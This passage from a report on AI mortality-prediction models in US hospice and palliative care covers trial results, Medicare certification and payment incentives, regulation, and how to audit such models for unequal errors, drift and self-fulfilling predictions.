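The closest comparison may be *Palliative Care Initiated in the Emergency Department*, a randomized trial at 29 US emergency departments that also used a staggered start. It included people aged 66 or over who had been in Medicare for the previous 12 months and whose score on the Gagne index, which combines diagnoses into a measure of risk, corresponded to a short-term risk of death above 30%. The programme trained emergency staff in palliative care and in talking about serious illness, among other measures. It did not reduce hospital admissions. Because the index only determined which patients the researchers studied, the trial tested the programme more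 than the flag.

OPEN MINDS's *Mass General Brigham ACO Pilot Of Smart Hospice AI Tool* describes a smaller project focused on hospice, a six-month pilot among hospitalized Medicare patients who had repeatedly stayed in skilled nursing facilities. The tool identified 17 people whom staff would not otherwise have referred for a palliative care or hospice consultation. By January 2024, four of them were in hospice, seven were considering it, two had not yet discussed it and four had died without entering hospice. The pilot had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the four in hospice would have enrolled anyway.

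### What the algorithm itself contributed

The Pennsylvania trial combined the algorithm's predictions with performance feedback, a patient list and text messages. Manz and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these components, but they suspect the default text message may have mattered most.

The 40-week results suggest that the algorithm may not have helped clinicians find dying patients they would otherwise have missed. If it had, flagged patients should have accounted for a larger share of conversations once clinicians could see the flags, but that share hardly changed. In the control period, when the flags were hidden, 59 of 158 conversations (37%) took place at visits by patients the algorithm had flagged. With the reminders, 510 of 1,262 (40%) did.

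Clinicians were therefore already focusing on many of the same high-risk patients, and the new system seems mainly to have led them to hold more conversations overall. Manz and colleagues suggest that the reminders got clinicians used to thinking about mortality risk, which led to more conversations with unflagged patients too. If so, the algorithm may have had an indirect effect that these percentages don't capture. But the weekly email about each clinician's total number of conversations could also explain the increase.

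The Tennessee trial greatly increased palliative care visits with a simple points score, and the 2026 cancer trial selected patients only by the choice of treatment. Parikh told Penn LDI that he thought the benefit came "less with machine learning/AI specifically" than with aiming costly interventions at the right patients. He also thinks machine learning can do this more accurately than simpler criteria.

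Clinics still need some way of choosing patients to limit alert fatigue. A mortality model can produce a short list every week across many types of cancer, including for patients whose diagnosis alone indicates little about their prognosis. None of these trials tested whether a model's list is better than a simpler one. Testing that would require sending identical reminders about patients chosen in different ways, for example by the algorithm at some clinics and by cancer stage at others.

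## Moving from a prediction to hospice enrolment

In the trials, reminders led to more conversations about care goals but had little measurable effect on hospice use. A conversation is one of several steps towards enrolment. A clinician also has to confirm that the prognosis is poor, the patient has to want hospice, and doctors have to certify that the patient meets the six-month rule. Hospices, insurers and hospitals can gain or lose money when a patient enrols, which may affect whom they encourage to do so.

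### From a flag to an enrolment

When the model flags a patient, a clinician should first check whether the prediction fits. The record may be out of date, or the patient may be declining from something treatable, such as an infection or a drug's side effects. If the outlook still seems poor, the clinician asks what the patient wants and brings up hospice if it could help.

To make an informed choice, the patient needs to know what hospice would provide at home, how much of the daily care the family would have to provide and which treatments would stop. Since 1 October 2026, hospices have had to give every patient who enrols a list of the items, services and drugs that the hospice will not cover because it considers them unrelated to the terminal illness. Previously, patients received the list only if they asked, according to CMS's *Hospice News & Announcements*. Through the end of December,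 Medicare's contractors will not refuse to pay a hospice solely because the list is missing or incomplete. The list may often be short, since CMS considers "virtually all" services at the end of life related to the terminal condition, as MedPAC noted in its June report.

A hospice can admit a patient only if one of its doctors recommends it, with input from the patient's own doctor if there is one. CHAP's *CMS Posts FY 2026 Hospice Wage Index Final Rule* gives the current wording. The patient must also formally choose the benefit, which Medicare calls electing hospice, and Medicare won't pay for hospice without a certification. The paperwork need not delay care for someone close to death, because if the hospice can't get a written certification within two days, eCFR's text allows an oral one until the hospice bills Medicare.

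### What a prediction can add to a certification

Doctors can use a predicted risk when judging whether to certify a patient for hospice. It shows roughly how often similar patients die within six months, so a doctor who is too optimistic may revise the prognosis. It may also lead the doctor to look at the record again.

A doctor explaining why a particular patient is dying needs to give more than a predicted risk of 62%. A useful account might describe a woman with lung disease who has lost a tenth of her weight since August, is breathless at rest despite oxygen and has been in hospital three times since June. The model's flag may have led the doctor to notice those facts, but the doctor has to judge what they mean.

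The doctor must also sign a statement that they wrote the account themselves after reviewing the record or examining the patient. A doctor who pasted in an explanation generated by software could not honestly sign it. A hospice that certified everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would also break the rule, because nobody would have judged the individual cases. Turning away everyone below 50% would be just as arbitrary and would exclude most of the people who are going to die within six months.

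### A flagged patient who wants more treatment

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has bowel cancer that has spread to her liver. Her predicted risk of dying within six months is 35%, and her clinic flags everyone at 10% or above. Her oncologist reads her record and finds the prediction reasonable because her first treatment has stopped working and she has lost weight. But Ruth still walks to the shops and looks after herself.

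If the model is well calibrated, about 65 of every 100 patients with her predicted risk will be alive in six months. The oncologist also expects her to live more than six months, so could not certify her for hospice even if she asked.

Ruth doesn't ask. Her granddaughter is getting married in five months, and she would put up with tiredness and hospital visits for a better chance of being there. The oncologist explains how often the next drug works, its side effects and what would probably happen without it. They agree to talk again after the next scan, or sooner if she is admitted to hospital. Ruth starts the drug and sees a palliative care specialist about her pain. The conversation was worth having even though hospice would have been the wrong choice.

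Ruth could still have refused hospice even if the oncologist had thought she had three months to live. MedPAC stresses in its March chapter that patients should be free to stay with conventional care until they die. If Ruth had enrolled, she would probably have had to give up the drug. In a March presentation, MedPAC (2026) concluded that paying hospices a flat daily rate may discourage some from providing complex treatments that relieve symptoms, such as dialysis, blood transfusions and radiation.

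### An unflagged patient who wants hospice

Frank, also invented, is 84 and has heart failure. His insurer's model predicts a 7% risk, so it does not flag him. Over the past two months he has stopped leaving his bedroom, he is breathless at rest, and he eats very little. He has told his daughter he will not go back to hospital. Because he has stayed at home, he has generated few bills, and the insurer's most recent complete data are four months old.

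His doctor might take the missing flag as a sign that he isn't dying. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treat this kind of mistake as a form of automation bias in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and it includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

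The doctor should still check whether Frank's decline is treatable, for example by adjusting his heart medicines. If it isn't, she can refer him to hospice that day. Medicare doesn't require a flag or a minimum predicted risk. The hospice doctor can certify him based on his breathlessness, weight loss and time in bed. If the 7% appears in his record, it would be sensible to add a sentence saying the prediction used data from before his decline, in case an auditor asks about it.

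### When a patient outlives the prognosis

Frank may live longer than his doctors expect. Hospice doctors can keep recertifying him while his outlook remains poor, but if he stabilises or improves, they may have to discharge him.

*My Husband Was Kicked Out of Hospice for Dying Too Slowly* (Clark, 2026), an August article for KFF Health News, describes how the journalist Kim Clark's husband refused two more risky operations in January after doctors gave him weeks to live. At home, with hospice care, he slept better and regained weight and strength. By May he was gardening and baking pies again, and the couple agreed with the hospice's decision to discharge him.

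About 1 in 16 hospice patients lose their eligibility in this way, according to Clark. The official figures suggest that this is a share of people leaving hospice rather than of everyone enrolled. In fiscal 2025, CMS counted 88,851 discharges of patients who were no longer terminally ill, equal to 4.6% of the 1,920,708 people who used hospice that year, or about 1 in 22. But live discharges made up 19.1% of all discharges, and 31.1% of live discharges were for loss of eligibility, so loss of eligibility accounted for 5.9% of all discharges, or about 1 in 17.

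More patients leave hospice alive by choice than because they lose eligibility. In 2025, 102,147 live discharges were by the patient's choice. Another 50,866 patients moved out of the hospice's area and 37,527 transferred to another hospice. The live discharge rate has risen from 16.9% to 19.1% since 2021, but the number of patients discharged as no longer terminally ill has hardly changed.

CMS doesn't break these figures down by diagnosis, but *Medicare Hospice Use Patterns Among Patients with Alzheimer's Disease or Related Dementias* (2025), a brief from the federal health policy office ASPE, does for 4.6 million people in hospice between 2016 and 2019.

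| Main diagnosis | Left hospice alive | Patient chose to leave | No reason given in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulatory disease | 10.7% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Dementia | 10.0% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Other neurological disease or stroke | 9.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Lung disease | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 5.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Cancer | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| All patients | 7.8% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

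The last column includes patients who were no longer terminally ill. On that measure, people with dementia were about five times as likely as people with cancer to leave hospice alive. The rates are lower than CMS's partly because the brief counted only each person's last stay in the period, so a patient who left, came back and then died in hospice counted as a death.

Discharge can harm patients who are stable only because they are getting a lot of help. A hospice has to give only two days' notice. Krista Harrison, a hospice researcher, told Clark about her stepfather, who had a disease similar to Parkinson's. When his hospice discharged him, the family had to replace his hospital bed, oxygen, aides and prescriptions, and he died six weeks later.

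A patient who disagrees with a discharge can appeal to an independent reviewer, according to Medicare.gov's *Fast appeals*. The deadline is noon on the day before coverage ends, so a family given the minimum notice may have only a few hours to appeal. Patients can also enrol again later or try another hospice straight away.

A mortality model would be a poor guide to these discharge decisions. Developers often leave current hospice patients out of the training data. People in hospice also have fewer of the hospital stays, scans and clinic visits that raise predicted risk, so the prediction could fall while the patient was getting worse. Makar and colleagues' model did worst for patients with dementia, for whom discharge decisions are especially hard.

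### Who gains when a patient enrols

Medicare pays a hospice for every day a patient is enrolled, whether or not staff visit. In fiscal 2026 the basic rate for routine care at home was $231 a day for the first 60 days and $182 a day after that, according to MedPAC (2025). At those rates, a ten-day stay brings in $2,310 and a year-long stay $69,370. Staff visit most in the first and last days of a stay, so the days in between cost the hospice the least.

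A yearly cap limits these gains. A hospice must repay any Medicare payments above $35,361 multiplied by its number of patients. Medicare pays roughly $35,361 for a 178-day stay, but the cap limits the average payment per patient rather than each patient's total. A hospice with one patient who stays a year and two who stay ten days would receive $73,990, well below its cap of $106,083.

Hospices do best financially with many long stays and enough short ones to keep within Medicare's payment cap. MedPAC divided hospices into five equal groups by their share of stays longer than 180 days. In 2023, the group with the fewest long stays lost 4.8% on its Medicare patients, and the middle group made 16.7%. The group with the most long stays lost 1.1% after repaying what it owed under the cap.

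Private Medicare Advantage plans gain financially when their most expensive members choose hospice. Traditional Medicare then takes over paying for hospice and most other medical care, and the plan loses most of its monthly payment for each of these members. If Medicare pays a plan $3,000 a month for a patient whose care costs $10,000, the plan is about $7,000 a month better off once the patient enrols. If a frail but stable patient's care costs less than the payment, the plan does better when the patient stays out of hospice.

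MedPAC recommended in 2014 that Medicare Advantage plans cover hospice, so that one organisation would be responsible for all of a patient's care. CMS tested this with plans that volunteered from 2021 to 2024, then ended the test because of operational problems and falling participation.

Accountable care organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than a set target. They gain if hospice replaces expensive hospital care in the last weeks or months, but a patient who declines slowly in hospice for a year could cost them more than the same patient would have in ordinary care. Evidence is mixed on whether hospice saves Medicare money, so these groups can't count on savings from earlier enrolment.

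Hospitals and specialists paid a fee for each service earn more if treatment continues. MedPAC lists this incentive among the possible reasons so many patients enter hospice only in their last week of life.

### Incentives and evidence of misuse

Insurers and provider groups use mortality predictions. Of the examples described earlier, the New York plan's model and Cigna's were meant to find members for palliative care, and Mass General Brigham's tool was for an accountable care organisation. These published accounts describe offers of extra care. None reports that an insurer used a prediction to refuse treatment or push a member into hospice, but an insurer that did so would have little reason to publish it.

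Recent rates of hospice use don't suggest that private plans are steering large numbers of members into hospice. If they were, their members would probably use it more than people in traditional Medicare do. Among people who died in 2010, 47.2% of private plan members had used hospice, compared with 42.8% of those in traditional Medicare, but by 2024 the figure was 52.9% for both. The two groups differ in other ways, and these figures don't rule out pressure on individual patients.

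Insurers are also buying hospices. UnitedHealth Group acquired Amedisys, a large home health and hospice company, in 2025. An insurer that owns a hospice can gain twice when a member enrols there, because the plan stops paying for the member's treatment and the hospice collects the daily rate. This incentive gives regulators a reason to watch such companies, though it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

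There is stronger evidence of abuse by hospices themselves, though it doesn't involve mortality models. About 28% of hospices exceeded the payment cap in 2023, and these hospices cared for about 8% of patients. They tend to have longer stays and more live discharges than other hospices, even among patients with similar diagnoses. MedPAC thinks this pattern suggests that they admit patients who don't qualify. California's state auditor found dozens of separately licensed hospices in a single building in Los Angeles County, and signs that some hospices in the county had used the stolen identities of medical staff.

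Hospices may also discharge patients for financial reasons. *Regulatory Update* (2024), from California's hospice association, CHAPCA, quotes MedPAC on a CMS contractor's study, which found that live discharges increased as hospices approached or passed the cap. This could mean that some hospices were encouraging patients to leave.

A hospice seeking profitable long-stay patients could largely find them by diagnosis and residence, without machine learning. Among patients who died in 2024, the average stay was 169 days for those with neurological conditions and 51 days for those with cancer. It was 174 days for people in assisted living. A mortality model could make the selection more precise, for example by finding people who are ill enough for a doctor to certify them for hospice but likely to live for another year.

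Some hospices also provide much less care for the same daily rate. *Medicare Hospice* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the 20% of hospices with the fewest visits per patient averaged about half as many as the comparison hospices. A patient who enrols early in one of these hospices may give up treatment and receive little care in return.

### When earlier hospice is what the patient wants

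An organisation can profit from a decision that is also good for the patient. Some patients who enrol only in their last days would have enrolled earlier if a doctor had raised the subject. Clark's husband chose hospice because he didn't want more operations, and he had several good months at home. At the typical hospice, 82% of family carers who answer Medicare's survey rate it 9 or 10 out of 10.

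These ratings show that it would be a mistake to block early referrals simply because someone profits from them. But they come from the families of people who chose hospice, so others might not be happier if they enrolled. The patient's doctor can protect against pressure by offering the same choices whoever is paying and by making hospice as easy to refuse as to accept. An insurer could avoid setting enrolment or savings targets for the staff who offer hospice. It could also record how many flagged patients turn hospice down, since very few refusals may mean that patients are being pressured.

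### Rules for the software

The FDA regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must use information about the patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must offer recommendations that support a professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

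The FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The 2022 version said that a risk score for a specific disease would not qualify for the exemption. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the new version drops that statement. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against some risk scores if they meet the other conditions, though the guidance doesn't declare risk scores exempt.

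According to Faruq and Deoras, the FDA policy covers software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if it uses a patient's clinical details and published evidence and helps doctors and patients plan. It doesn't cover software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide urgent treatment. A six-month mortality model that prompts a conversation about care goals looks much more like the FDA's first example.

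To benefit from the policy, the developer still has to explain in plain language how it built and tested the model and what data the model uses. Those data must be well understood and accepted for the purpose. A model that depends heavily on whether someone ordered a cholesterol test, as Cigna's did, might not meet that condition. The exemption also applies only to software for health professionals, so it wouldn't cover RESPECT, a calculator for families.

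A 2024 federal rule required companies that sell certified medical-record systems, starting in January 2025, to give users information about predictive tools, including how the developers had tested them. In December 2025 the government proposed removing that requirement. Hospitals can write the same requirement into their contracts so that they don't depend on the rule.

Anti-discrimination law places duties on the hospital or insurer that uses a model. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US health department, HHS, applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". These include tools for risk prediction and prognosis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth,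 AI*. The rule also covers tools that don't use a computer, such as paper flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. It could therefore cover a printed checklist for hospice eligibility.

Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, which includes making reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that changes at HHS had made future enforcement uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remains in force, so the duties on decision tools appear to stand. Many mortality models use age, and Makar and colleagues' model also used race, so a hospital using such a model would need to examine how those variables affect its patients.

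### Hospice fraud enforcement

Medicare has concentrated its checks on Arizona, California, Nevada and Texas, where the number of hospices has grown fastest. Since July 2023, it has reviewed medical records before paying new hospices in those states. By June 2025 it had reviewed claims from 668 hospices and expelled 122 of them from Medicare, according to MedPAC. Medicare extended these reviews to established hospices in the four states in September 2024, and it has a pilot project that examines claims after a patient's first 90 days.

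The Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) lists House hearings on Medicare fraud in February and March 2026. According to CMS (2026), a rule change announced in July lets more of a hospice's doctors discharge patients. Previously, only the medical director could.

A hospice could not defend a false certification by pointing to a model's prediction, because the doctor has signed a statement that the judgement and the written account are their own. But if auditors began to treat a low predicted risk as evidence against a certification, doctors at honest hospices might hesitate to admit patients like Frank.

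Audits already put some pressure on hospices to discharge patients. Medicare can demand its money back if auditors decide that a hospice hasn't shown that a patient is terminally ill, and Clark reports that even good hospices worry about this. The patients most at risk of discharge are those with dementia, heart disease and Parkinson's, who can remain very ill for months without getting measurably worse.

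## Auditing a model in use: unequal errors, drift and feedback

A mortality model can pass every test before launch and still go wrong in use. It may miss more deaths in some groups of patients than in others, or become less accurate as medicine changes. Doctors' responses to its flags may also change who dies, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. A hospital or insurer can detect these problems only by recording the model's predictions and following what happens to the patients.

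### What to record

The log should cover every prediction, not just the flags, because staff must follow unflagged patients to count missed deaths. Each entry needs the date, model version, inputs (including which were missing), predicted risk and threshold. Staff should then add who saw the flag, what they did, which treatments the patient received and the date of any death. To compare groups, they also need each patient's age, sex, race, language, insurance and clinic, even if the model uses none of these.

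In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford, Epic's End of Life Care Index and one that Stanford had built for hospital patients. To avoid waiting for deaths, they asked doctors the surprise question and counted a flag as correct if the doctor answered "I would not be surprised." Epic's software calculated new scores every day, but the auditors could not retrieve past ones, so for cancer inpatients they had to compare scores from one day in June 2021 with answers that doctors gave between August 2021 and March 2022.

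The Epic index flagged 27% of the patients whose death within a year would not have surprised the doctors, and Stanford's model flagged 89%. Stanford's model also flagged far more patients overall (75% against 21%), and its scores were up to date, whereas the Epic scores dated from June. Some of the patients the Epic index missed may have become much sicker since then.

The audit took an average of 115 staff hours for each of three clinical settings, spread over eight to ten months. Staff spent much of that time collecting doctors' answers, with chocolates as an incentive. A hospital that logged predictions and deaths automatically could avoid most of this work.

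### How equal calibration can hide unequal errors

Claims and medical records show an illness only if someone has diagnosed or treated it. A man with heart failure who sees a cardiologist will have diagnoses, tests and prescriptions on record. Another man who is just as ill but can't afford the visits, or can't get to them, may have only a single emergency bill. The model will probably predict a lower risk of death for the second man.

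Checking calibration may not reveal the problem. Suppose a model flags patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 die, but people in group B see doctors less often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 40% (flagged) | 200 people, 80 die | 100 people, 40 die |
| Low predicted risk (not flagged) | 800 people at 2.5%, 20 die | 900 people at 6.7%, 60 die |
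| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| Share of deaths missed | 20% | 60% |

The predicted risks match the observed deaths in both groups, and a flag indicates the same risk in each. But the model misses three times as many deaths in group B, because the records contain too little information to distinguish most of the dying patients from everyone else. A lower threshold for group B would not help, since the 60 people who died had the same predicted risk as 840 who survived. The model would need better information, such as a nurse's assessment of how well each patient manages at home.

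An audit should compare groups on the share of deaths missed, as well as calibration, positive predictive value and the share of survivors flagged. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, argue that when a flag prompts a conversation, missed deaths are the most important error, because an unnecessary conversation does little harm. But they warn that consistently more false alarms in one group could cause alert fatigue.

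### New York University's 60-day model

*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) describes a random forest that predicts death or entry into hospice within 60 days of hospital admission. It uses 9,614 variables from the previous year's records and usually produces a prediction within minutes of admission. New York University (NYU) ran the model at two hospitals in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. The Brooklyn hospital had joined the shared record system only in August 2016, so it supplied about 10% of the admissions used for training but 38% of those in the later test. The AUC was 0.84 in Brooklyn and 0.89 in Manhattan.

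Clinicians wanted three in four flags to be correct. At the threshold that achieved this in the test data, the model identified only 4.6% of the patients who died or entered hospice. In Brooklyn, 92% of flags were correct, well above the 75% target, which means the threshold was too strict there. During nine months of live use from October 2018, the model flagged 104 of 41,728 admissions, only ten of them in Brooklyn. With a separate Brooklyn threshold, set to make 75% of flags correct, it would have flagged 55 admissions there. A lower threshold could therefore have helped, unlike in the example of groups A and B.

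Of the 104 flags, 27 were badly timed, for instance because the patient was already being admitted for hospice care. Of the other 77 patients, 50 (65%) died or entered hospice within 60 days, which is below the 75% target, but with so few patients the shortfall could be due to chance. The researchers followed only flagged patients, so the live results can't show how many deaths the model missed at any of the hospitals.

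The system also made no prediction for about 8,000 of the 49,785 admissions it detected. It skipped children and anyone with no earlier records, who probably account for most of the 8,000. Adults without earlier records may include those with the worst access to care, and an audit limited to patients with predictions would leave out these adults' deaths.

### Results by race and ethnicity

Ganta and colleagues tested a model of death within 180 days on 43,274 cancer patients at Mount Sinai, another New York health system.

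| Recorded race | Died | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9% | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Black | 15% | 28% | 32% | 28% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Other or unknown | 11% | 29% | 28% | 25% |

The share of deaths missed hardly varied between groups. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any two groups whose rates had a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, and every comparison passed. Because they applied this limit to sensitivity (the share of deaths the model found), it allowed large differences in the share missed. A model that found 71% of deaths in one group and 57% in another would have passed, although it would have missed 29% in the first and 43% in the second.

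A bigger concern is that, for patients who died, the researchers used data from the last 30 days of life, when serious illness is easiest to detect. The model might miss similar shares of deaths across patient groups at that point but unequal shares five months earlier, when patients with poor access to care may not yet have a diagnosis.

The Stanford audit found a much larger gap. Among cancer inpatients, the Epic index flagged 28 of the 105 cases in which death within a year would not have surprised the oncologist. For Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other", it flagged two of 22 such cases, and none of the 13 involving men. But the numbers are small, some patients appear more than once, and the judgments came from only two oncologists. The index may have underestimated these patients' risk, or the oncologists may have overestimated it. The result justifies checking the index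 against actual deaths.

Poor data on race would make that harder. Lu and colleagues surveyed ten clinicians and programme leaders, and eight named the quality of demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

### Including or removing race and income

Removing race from a model does not necessarily make its results more equal across groups. When Major and Aphinyanaphongs removed race and ethnicity, the differences between groups got worse.

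Suppose that people in a poor district see a doctor only when they are very ill, so those with three visits in a year have a 20% risk of death. In a rich district, people with three visits have a 10% risk. A model without information on income or district might give everyone with three visits a 15% risk, which is too low for the poorer patients and too high for the richer ones. Adding income would correct both errors. Leaving it out may not remove its influence, because other variables, such as the insurance status used by the Epic index, can carry similar information.

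Including such variables can also carry past mistreatment into future decisions. If hospitals undertreated a group and its members died sooner as a result, a model may correctly predict a higher risk for them. If a flag leads to a conversation or a palliative care visit, they will get more help. But if doctors use the prediction to withhold an effective treatment, they repeat the original harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) points out. A hospital should test the model with and without these variables, compare how many deaths each version fails to predict in each group, and choose the version that best suits the flag's purpose.

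### Whether models widen or narrow existing gaps

Many researchers worry that mortality models will entrench inequity. In *Understanding Responsible Development in AI-Based Clinical Prediction Models for Mortality*, a plan for a review of hospital models, Martens, Holodinsky and colleagues (2026) cite biased training data and the use of models beyond their intended purpose as possible causes.

Yet in the Pennsylvania trial, the reminders had a larger effect on conversations with Medicaid patients than with others. Manz and colleagues suggest that the system counteracted biases that had made clinicians less likely to talk to these patients. This is plausible because, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, clinicians may assume people from minority backgrounds don't want such conversations. A reminder based on predicted risk could make clinicians less likely to act on that assumption.

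But the evidence for a larger effect is weak. The researchers looked for differences by age, race and ethnicity, sex, insurance and type of clinic, and only insurance produced a significant result (P = 0.03). Five independent comparisons would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The finding also concerns conversations rather than missed deaths. An algorithm could miss more deaths among Medicaid patients and still leave them better off than when doctors chose whom to talk to without any prompt. Auditors therefore need to compare each group's care with its care before the model, as well as comparing the model's errors between groups.

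### How models drift

A model's accuracy can also change over time, which researchers call drift. If a new drug doubles survival in one type of lung cancer, a model trained on patients treated before the drug will overestimate the risk of death for those who take it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* also lists changes in preventive care and in the mix of patients as causes. Coding changes can affect a model more abruptly. If a hospital replaces the code for a home oxygen order and nobody updates the model, every patient will suddenly appear to have stopped using oxygen.

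An epidemic can change both who dies and who goes to the doctor. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 visits by cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania, where the six-month algorithm was already in use. It compared visits from January 2019 to February 2020 with visits from June to December 2020.

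| | Before the pandemic | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged at the 10% threshold | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Deaths missed | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no recent blood test | 17.7% | 24.1% |

Overall mortality, the patients' ages and their other illnesses had hardly changed, so the drop in flags did not mean that patients were healthier. The researchers calculated the share of deaths missed using each patient's first visit in each period. When they used a random visit instead, the share still rose, from 28.5% to 40.2%.

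Missing blood tests were one likely cause of the fall in average predicted risk. In the later period, the average was 1.5% at visits with no recent test and 14.0% at other visits. Before the pandemic, patients without tests were probably healthier on average, but in 2020 some very ill patients stayed away from the laboratory too. If the share of visits without tests had stayed at 17.7%, the average predicted risk would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0%, so the increase in missing tests accounts for only about 0.8 points of the 2.2-point fall. Parikh and colleagues report that predicted risks began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

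The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and the overall ability to rank patients did not markedly decline. The algorithm could still miss many more deaths, because a small fall in everyone's predicted risk can move many patients below the 10% threshold without changing their ranking.

Models that depend less on recent visits and tests may be more stable. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that used only information available at diagnosis. The model had an AUC of 0.840 and stayed calibrated across the COVID-19 years without adjustment. But such a model can't account for a patient's decline after diagnosis.

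### When a fall in accuracy is not the model's fault

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses an algorithm to calculate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the algorithm's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores. The rise in the false alarm rate meant about 18,000 extra false alarms.

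The study measured performance at a threshold that always flags the riskiest 10% of veterans. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who died or were hospitalized within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The algorithm flagged about 48% of these cases in both years, so positive predictive value fell almost entirely because there were fewer cases to find. Retraining the model would not have changed that, but a threshold based on predicted risk might have reduced the number of flags. The AUC was also stable, although calibration worsened among the veterans at highest risk.

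### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Accuracy becomes harder to interpret once doctors act on the flags. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody sees the flags, 40 of the 100 die within six months, as do 45 of the other 900. If doctors see the flags, they might stop offering flagged patients a treatment that was keeping some of them alive, so that 55 die. Or they might look more carefully for treatable problems, such as infections, so that only 25 die.

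| | Flags hidden | Doctors withdraw useful treatment | Doctors provide better care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| Deaths among 900 unflagged patients | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 55% | 36% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

When doctors withdraw useful treatment, 15 more people die and every measure of accuracy improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They call the prophecy self-defeating when better care results in 15 fewer deaths and makes the model appear to be failing.

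Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die even sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

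Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on whose care changed.

| Change after the model's introduction | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients lose a treatment everyone used to get | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients gain a treatment nobody used to get | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients lose a treatment everyone used to get | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients gain a treatment nobody used to get | Benefit | Harm |

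The AUC rises when the gap in death rates between high-risk and low-risk patients widens. A wider gap means that more high-risk patients are dying if only their care has changed, or that fewer low-risk patients are dying if only theirs has.

These results apply to a simplified hospital, where one yes-or-no characteristic divides the patients, everyone used to receive the same care and nothing else changes. In simulations that met these conditions, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. In a real hospital, a change in AUC could have many other causes, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on the AUC than as a way to diagnose harm.

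Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion does not follow for conversations about care goals, which can spare someone a last week in intensive care without changing the date of death. An earlier death is also not always a harm, since a patient who understands the prognosis may choose to refuse a ventilator. Auditors therefore need to know what patients wanted as well as when they died.

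The choice of outcome can more directly make a prediction self-fulfilling. A prediction from NYU's model counts as correct if the patient enters hospice within 60 days. If doctors responded to the model's flags by referring patients to hospice, each enrolment in that period would make the model look more accurate, even if the patient had a year to live.

### Withholding some flags at random

Comparing death rates before and after launch can't reliably separate these cases, because patients and treatments also change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomizes which clinicians have access to the model. The system still calculates a prediction for every patient, so auditors can compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the flag with those whose doctors did not.

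Suppose 55% of flagged patients die within six months when doctors can see the flags. If 40% die when the flags are hidden, showing the flags is leading to more deaths. If 55% die either way, showing the flags is not affecting survival, and a rise from 40% before launch must have another cause, such as sicker patients.

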